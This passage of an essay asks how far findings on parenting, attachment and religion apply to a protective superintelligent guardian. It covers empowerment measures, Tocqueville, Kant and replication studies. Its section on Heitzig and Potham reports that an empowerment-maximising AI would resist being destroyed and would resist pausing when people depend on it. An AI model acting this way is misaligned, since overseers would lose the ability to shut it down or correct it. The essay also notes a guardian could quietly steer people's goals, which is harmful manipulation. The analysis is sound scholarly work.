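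Yudkowsky offered this picture as his own guess and thought it would be wrong to program it into an AI directly. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want on reflection. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that a preference for this procedure is still the designers' preference, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it on the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie into equal shares isn't on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it. That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Hanson, because a guardian that people had never agreed to would already have interfered with them on a very large scale before it began to hold back.

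### Counting a person's options

Some AI researchers have tried to turn non-interference into something a machine can calculate. Their measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is a measure of how many different outcomes an agent can bring about by its own actions:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is a person's present situation, A is the action she takes and S′ is the situation she ends up in. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the action reveals about the outcome. The maximum is taken over p(a), the possible ways of choosing among her actions, so the measure depends on what she could do and not on her habits. If every action has a predictable outcome, the formula reduces to log2 of the number of different outcomes she can reach, so two reachable outcomes give one bit and four give two.

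Suppose a hillwalker reaches a junction with four paths. Three lead to a lake, a village and a summit, and the fourth leads over a cliff in the fog.

| What the guardian does | Outcomes she can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lake, village, summit, death | log2 4 = 2 bits |
| Redirects all four paths to the village | Village | log2 1 = 0 bits |
| Redirects only the cliff path to the village | Lake, village, summit | log2 3 = 1.58 bits |
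| Redirects the cliff path, and builds a bridge to an island when she asks | Lake, village, summit, island | log2 4 = 2 bits |

The numbers reflect much of what is wrong with overprotection. When every path leads to the village, the walker is safe and can walk as much as she likes, but nothing she does changes where she ends up. Closing only the dangerous path takes away far less of her control, and help that she asked for can make up the loss.

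But the measure counts the walker's options regardless of which ones she values. If the guardian closed the path to the summit and left the cliff open, she would also have 1.58 bits. Counting her options on later days as well would solve part of this problem. A dead walker has only one possible future, which is 0 bits, so the guardian would have a reason to fence off the cliff, though it still wouldn't know that she had come for the summit.

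Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make a similar criticism and propose a different measure. They estimate a person's chance of attaining each of a wide range of possible goals, with a discount for delay. In the version they favour, they square these chances, add them up and take log2 of the total. Squaring gives more credit for reliable control. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log2(1 + 1), or 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has at best a half chance of getting any particular result, so she has log2(4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

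The measure excludes a person's actual goals by design, because people's goals change and are hard to infer. This protects her in one way, since a guardian using the measure wouldn't decide what she ought to want and then close off everything else. But a goal she has had since childhood counts no more than one she would never consider.

Heitzig and Potham then work out how an AI with this objective would behave, mostly in very simplified situations. It would sometimes ask people to confirm an order, in case they had given it by mistake. In one example, where people make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, it would ask once. It would also commit itself to responding predictably, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. That is a point in favour of Yudkowsky's public rules. Heitzig and Potham also expect, but don't formally prove, that it would give someone the means to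 harm herself only if it thought she most probably wouldn't.

Another, less comforting result of theirs is that the AI would usually let people pause it but would try to stop them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help permanently. It would also be less willing to let people pause it if they could do much less without it. So a guardian that had made people dependent would, by its own measure, have a good reason to stay switched on. This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's guardian that fades away.

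### Training assistants to hold back

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea of empowerment to a coding assistant. Programmers write a lot of predictable code that involves few real decisions. The researchers used a language model to find stretches of such code in existing programs, then trained the assistant to complete them and stop where the next step became hard to predict. Ordinary assistants often continue past that point, and the programmer has to fix their wrong guesses.

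Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 14 said they would enjoy using the restrained one more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary one, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the ordinary assistant's.

The result suggests that people like an assistant that leaves the decisions to them. It doesn't show whether they also keep more of their skill, because everyone worked without help first and with the two assistants afterwards, so the researchers couldn't see how people managed once the help was gone. An assistant that completes the predictable steps may also suit experts better than beginners. A five-year-old learning to tie her shoes needs to make each move herself, even when it's easy to predict.

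*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) comes closer to testing whether an assistant would let people do things for themselves. In one set of tests, a simulated student asks for guidance but not the answer, and an assistant scores well if it gives useful background and support without giving the answer. This is autonomy support, but an easy kind, because the student has asked for it. The choice is harder when the student just wants the answer.

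Commercial pressure may instead push assistants to accommodate users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants in real life, found that conversations with assistants have a meaningful potential to disempower users. It suggests that developers who train assistants for short-term satisfaction may inadvertently be undermining people's power in the long term. A guardian that learned from people's approval in the same way might also learn to accommodate them.

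Empowerment by itself also gives a guardian no strong reason to prepare people for its absence, because it measures what they can do while the guardian is there. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI would teach people useful skills, but they call this an intuition. To reduce dependence on the AI, they suggest also making it plan as though it might one day break down and act at random, or even turn against people. It would then have a reason to teach people to manage alone, as a mother does if she knows she may fall ill.

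## Whether humanity is enough like a child for the comparison to hold

Most parents expect to die before their children, so they have a strong reason to prepare them to manage alone. A guardian might outlast everyone it protected. Most of those people would be adults, who might never match its abilities and could do little to protect it in return. These differences undermine some parenting findings much more than others.

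### Growing up without catching up

In 1840, in the second volume of *Democracy in America*, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described a form of oppression that he thought had never existed before. He expected democratic nations to end up with guardians instead of tyrants. Such a government would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would foresee people's needs and manage their main concerns, and they would gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves. He wrote that its power would resemble a parent's if "its object was to prepare men for manhood", but he thought it would try to keep them children.

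By this test, a guardian is like a parent if it aims to help people grow up. But a guardian could have that aim and still fail, because people might be unable to grow up in the relevant sense. Some people who discuss AI argue that the guardian would therefore have to stay in charge permanently. Parents know from long experience that a child who can't be trusted with broken glass at two can be at ten, but nobody has comparable evidence that humanity is getting wiser. A superintelligence that expected to decide better than any human institution would have no obvious time to hand over control, unless people changed themselves so much that they were hardly human.

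This objection is serious, but it assumes that growing up means catching up with the parent. A grown woman needs to be able to earn a living, choose her friends and perhaps bring up children, even if she never matches her mother at everything. She can do all that while relying on a fire brigade whose work she couldn't do. People under a guardian could be adults in the same way, even if they could never stop a rogue superintelligence themselves. Protecting them from such dangers wouldn't count as overprotection, which concerns only risks they could handle.

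Pandemics are a harder case, because people can manage them to some extent and would get better with practice, but many would die in the process. A father may accept a broken wrist as part of his child's learning to ride a bicycle, but hardly anyone would accept an epidemic so that people could learn to manage one. For some dangers, then, it may be right for people to stay dependent even though they could learn to cope.

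Adulthood would also have an odd standard under this objection if the guardian had to let people destroy the world once they had grown up. Parents don't give their children that permission at eighteen. Part of growing up is no longer wanting to do such things, and societies restrain the adults who still do.

Tocqueville would probably have worried less about a guardian that dealt only with great dangers. He thought freedom mattered more in small things than in large ones, provided people could be sure of having one without the other. He believed daily interference in small matters wears people down until they stop using their own will. On that view, a guardian that vetoed one dangerous experiment a decade would do less harm than one that constantly reminded people about minor risks.

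Tocqueville also doubted that elections would solve the problem. People would console themselves with the thought that they had chosen their guardians, and after years of not running their own affairs they would choose badly. If he was right, a referendum on whether to have a guardian would mean most at the start, before people had come to rely on it. But he admitted that history offered no example of the state he had in mind, so this is a prediction.

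### Kant's objection to a fatherly ruler

In his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, the philosopher Immanuel Kant imagined a government that treated its people as a kind father treats his children. They would have to behave as if they couldn't tell what was good for them, and wait for the ruler to decide how they ought to be happy. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism". He argued that people disagree about what happiness is, so nobody may force their own idea of it on others. Each person may seek it in their own way as long as they leave everyone else the same freedom.

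Tocqueville predicted what protection does to people, and evidence could show that he was wrong. Kant would say that a fatherly guardian wrongs adults even if they all turn out cheerful, skilful and bold, because nobody has the right to decide for them. Studies of parents can't answer that objection, because a mother does have the right to decide for her two-year-old.

Kant's objection would still allow a guardian to stop people or rogue AIs from killing anyone. He thought a state should protect each person from attack by others, and he accepted a head of state whom nobody could coerce. But he would object if the guardian stopped a climber from risking only his own life.

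Kant also proposed a test that a guardian could apply to its rules, by asking whether a whole people could possibly agree to them. The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because Kant thought a law could be just even if the people would probably refuse it when asked. He also thought women, servants and labourers should have no vote but could still be protected by laws that others made. Everyone might be in that position under a guardian, and few people today would readily accept it.

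Kant may have been more tolerant of temporary guardianship. Taylor, a political theorist at the University of California, Davis, argues that Kant supported enlightened absolute monarchs as part of a transition to democratic self-government that the monarchs themselves would begin. But Kant's monarch was human, so his subjects could learn to do whatever he did. A guardian could likewise hand back the decisions that people are able to make, but it couldn't do the same with the defence against other superintelligences.

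Kant's earlier essay "What Is Enlightenment?" adds another difference between adults and children. He called people's immaturity self-incurred and blamed it on laziness and cowardice. A child can't help being immature and needs time to grow up. But waiting won't help an adult who lets a guardian decide where she lives and whom she marries, because she already has the ability to decide and isn't using it.

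### Care between unequals

A protector can help people become independent without expecting them to become its equals. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, Gopnik describes care as a way of helping others form their own goals, including goals the carer wouldn't have chosen. Parents do this for children, teachers for students and therapists for patients. These relationships are often very unequal, and they need no bargain because the carer comes to treat the other person's interests as part of her own. A therapist can care for a patient this way even if the patient will never know as much psychology as she does.

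This partly answers Kant's objection. A guardian that helped people pursue goals they had formed themselves wouldn't be imposing its own idea of happiness on them. But it would still have to be careful about how it helped them form those goals, because a superintelligence that was good at conversation could easily steer people towards whatever it preferred while believing it was only asking questions.

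Gopnik was writing about how humans might care for AIs, so she gives no particular reason to expect AIs to care for humans. She also describes a parent's task as turning a creature that can't make its own decisions into one that can. Most people under a guardian would have been making their own decisions for years before it arrived. The guardian would be more like a stranger offering to look after a forty-year-old than like a toddler's mother, so the right amount of everyday help would be low from the first day.

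She could also send the stranger away, as a patient can stop seeing a therapist, but nobody could leave a guardian that protected the whole planet. People could perhaps refuse its personal help, but they would still live in a world it had made safe.

### Protection that runs one way

Adults use secure bases too. Davis and Granqvist (2026), in *Attachment, Religion, and Spirituality*, note that people usually rely on caregivers in early childhood, then shift to close friends and romantic partners from adolescence onwards. Partners are roughly equals, though, and each protects the other. William Blatz thought adults should meet their need for security only in relationships of that kind.

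Much of what partners do for each other doesn't depend on getting anything back. Feeney and Thrush linked exploration to a spouse's availability, non-interference and encouragement. A husband can encourage his wife as she learns to drive, without interfering, whether or not she ever does the same for him. But everyone in that study was married and had chances to support their spouse too, so it doesn't show whether such support works equally well for people who only receive it.

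People under a guardian might miss looking after someone. Davis and Granqvist list caregiving as an inborn system separate from attachment, so receiving protection shouldn't satisfy the wish to give it. People could still look after their children, friends and dogs, and would lose this only if the guardian took over that work too. This is a reason for the guardian to be especially slow to take it over.

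Partners also have some power over each other. A husband who keeps interfering risks an argument and perhaps a divorce, and he may later need his wife's help. A guardian might need nothing from the people it protected. Its restraint would then have to come from its own motives or from how its developers built it, because people annoyed by its interference would have little to threaten it with.

### One protector for billions

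Attachment figures usually know a lot about the people who rely on them. A nurse can't get to know every child in a city, but a machine might. It could remember each person's history better than their parents do and talk to everyone at once, so the number of people in its care wouldn't by itself prevent it from being someone's attachment figure. People might still find it less comforting to confide in something that knew everyone else equally well.

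People might instead treat the guardian as an institution, like a health service. Even then, their personal relationships might affect how they saw it. *In the State We Trust?* (Gruneau Brulin, Lindholm and Granqvist, 2022) surveyed 284 Americans and 280 Swedes. People who disliked closeness and dependence in their relationships had less trust in welfare services such as public healthcare and unemployment benefits. This held after the researchers controlled for political views, religiosity and recent experiences such as unemployment. Worry about being abandoned had no such link with trust.

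Some people might therefore distrust a guardian for reasons that have little to do with its record. But the survey doesn't show that anyone is attached to a welfare state, and hardly anyone would grieve for an unemployment office if another one paid the same benefits. The survey also shows that people don't necessarily trust a large protector. Sweden has one of the most extensive welfare states in the world, but average trust was 3.8 out of 7 there and 3.5 in the United States. The gap may be small because Swedes expect more.

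An institution could still provide part of what a secure base provides. Tocqueville admired courts because they help only when asked but must hear even the humblest person who asks. They are available without interfering, and this requires no affection on either side. He valued courts most as a defence against governments that meddled in everything. People under a guardian might want a court where they could complain about the guardian, though it would be of little use unless the guardian obeyed its rulings.

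### Attachment to God

For many people, God is already an all-powerful protector of billions. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Lee Kirkpatrick and Phillip Shaver proposed that believers can be attached to God much as a child is to a parent. Believers pray when they are ill or frightened, expect comfort, and say that their faith gives them strength. Pehr Granqvist, a Swedish psychologist, has done much of the later research. According to Davis and Granqvist, children become more able to form attachments to figures they can't see as their imagination matures.

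If this is right, several of the differences between a guardian and a parent don't rule out attachment. Believers don't protect God in return, and they have no prospect of becoming God's equals. God also looks after everyone, but many believers feel God knows them personally. A questionnaire on attachment to God includes the statement "God knows when I need support".

The review *Attachment theory and religion* cites surveys, experiments and longitudinal studies in which many religious people experienced God as a safe haven and secure base. The evidence that they turn to God when frightened is less solid than this suggests. Earlier experiments had found that reminders of threat brought God more readily to mind. Gruneau Brulin, Hill and colleagues (2018) tried to repeat this finding in Sweden and the United States in *Religion vs. the Welfare State*, but reminders of threat did not bring either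 God or public welfare more readily to mind.

Some people seem to come to God through the trust they learned from sensitive, religious parents, while others seem to come looking for what unreliable parents didn't give them. A guardian might likewise appeal most to people with little human support, who would gain the most from its comfort and suffer most if it failed.

### Whether thinking about God makes people bolder

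To act as a secure base, God would have to make believers more willing to try things. Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015), in *Anticipating divine protection?*, seemed to show this. In their first experiment, 61 people unscrambled sentences, and half of the participants got sentences that included religious words such as "divine". Everyone then rated how likely they were to take each of 40 risks. In the second, 202 people described a recreational risk they had been considering, did the same word task, and rated how likely they were to take that risk in the next month. In both experiments, people who had seen the religious words were more willing to take risks.

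The team found similar results in several other ways. In one experiment, people could earn an extra 25 cents by looking at bright colours that they were told might damage their eyes. After reading a paragraph about God, 95.5 per cent chose to look, compared with 84.3 per cent after reading about something else. Religious reminders also made activities such as backcountry skiing seem less dangerous, and the researchers thought this was why people took more risks. The reminders had the strongest effect on people who saw God as a reliable source of safety.

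Gervais and colleagues then repeated the first two experiments with far more people in *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* (2020). They consulted two of the original researchers and registered their plans in advance. The table shows each effect in standard deviations, where a positive number means people were more willing to take risks after thinking of God. It also includes a later experiment by White, Dean and Laurin.

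| Experiment | People | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 40 risks, original | 61 | 0.57 | 0.04 to 1.09 |
| List of 40 risks, replication | 556 | 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.30 |
| A risk of one's own, original | 202 | 0.32 | 0.04 to 0.60 |
| A risk of one's own, replication | 548 | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.06 |
| A risk of one's own, thinking directly about God | 631 | 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.44 |

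Neither replication found a reliable effect, and in the second the difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. About six in ten participants believed in God, but believers responded no differently from the others. When Gervais and colleagues combined all four experiments, the data favoured no effect over a standard alternative by about 11 to 1. They also noted that most of the original results had only just reached statistical significance, which is unlikely if the effect is real. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one other attempt, which also failed.

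Cindel White, Chloe Dean and Kristin Laurin, who had worked on the original experiments, suspected that unscrambling sentences was too weak a reminder of God, so they designed a more direct test. According to Nautilus' *Thinking About God May Encourage Risk-Taking*, they asked 631 American Christians to write about a risk they had considered taking, and later to rate how willing they were to take it in the next three months. Before the rating, the researchers told one group to "think about God's influence over what happens in your life". They told the other group only to think about how likely they were to take the risk.

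The people who thought about God were more willing to take career, social and recreational risks, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Leap of Faith*. The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had thought about God would be the more willing about 58 per cent of the time.

This is the best of these experiments, because the sample was large, the plan was public in advance, and the participants believed in the protector they were thinking about. They reported only what they were willing to do, though, and some may have given the answer they thought a person of faith should give. But when the researchers asked them to guess the hypothesis, over 90 per cent of the guesses had nothing to do with God or religion.

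The experiment also compared Christians who had just thought about God with Christians who hadn't been asked to, so it shows what happens when people have their protector in mind. White says it can't show whether religious people take more risks than others. If a guardian worked in the same way, people might get little courage from it when they forgot it was there.

In the 2018 study in Sweden and the United States, Gruneau Brulin and colleagues reminded some people of religion and others of public welfare, a protector whose existence nobody doubts. Neither reminder generally increased risk-taking. The religious reminder did so among highly religious people, which fits White's result, but people in Sweden became less willing to take risks after it. The welfare result counts against the idea that any dependable protector makes people bolder, although benefits such as sick pay offer little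 protection against the physical risks of activities like skydiving.

### Protection people can check

People would be able to observe a guardian's protection, and many believers think they have observed God's. According to Nautilus, 97 per cent of Americans with faith in the biblical God report that he has kept them from harm at least once. But an outsider can't check those cases, and a believer whose house burns down may conclude that God had a reason. Anyone could check a guardian's record, including the attacks it failed to stop.

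A visible record could make people surer of a guardian than many believers are of God, so the guardian might affect their boldness more. The record would also help them judge which risks the guardian covered. Someone who rides a motorcycle without a helmet because she trusts in God may be badly mistaken about the danger. If a guardian published its rules, she could check whether it would save her before deciding whether to wear one.

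Failures would be equally visible. In the last of their experiments, Kupor and colleagues had people take a risk that turned out badly. Those first reminded of God felt more negatively towards God afterwards than those who weren't. Other results from the same set of experiments have failed to replicate, so this one should be repeated before anyone relies on it. Still, it is plausible that people resent a protector more when they had been counting on it.

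### Which findings depend on childhood

The table sorts the main findings on parents by whether they should also apply to adults under a guardian.

| Finding or advice | Does it depend on being a child? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Early care affects how secure someone becomes | Mostly | Early life is a sensitive period for attachment, though Davis and Granqvist say that change remains possible throughout life. |
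| Toddlers explore more when their mother is visibly paying attention | Unclear | Adults can know that help is available without looking, though thinking about God made Christians slightly bolder. |
| Availability, restraint and encouragement go with exploration | No | The same features mattered between spouses, who could also support each other. |
| People do worse alone after someone has done the work for them | No | Adults solved fewer problems after losing an AI assistant. |
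| Autonomy support goes with wellbeing | No | The link also appears in adults, though it is weaker than in adolescents. |
| Overparenting goes with slightly more anxiety | Unclear | Most of the evidence comes from students describing their own parents. |
| A protector should step back as skills grow | Partly | This works for things people can learn to do, but not for dangers they could never handle. |
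| A protector may refuse comfort that someone wants, for their own good | Yes | Parents have authority over a child that nobody has over a competent adult. |

The parenting findings that depend least on the protected person being a child are mostly about how a protector behaves from day to day, while those that depend on it most are about how character forms or what a parent has the right to decide.

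Even the findings about childhood could become relevant in later generations. Adults alive when a guardian arrived would already have learned from other people how far to trust a protector, but their grandchildren would have known the guardian all their lives. Those children would presumably still have parents to comfort them, so the guardian might affect them mainly by changing how their parents raised them. A mother who knew that the guardian would catch her son if he fell could let him climb higher, but she might also see less reason to teach him how to climb.
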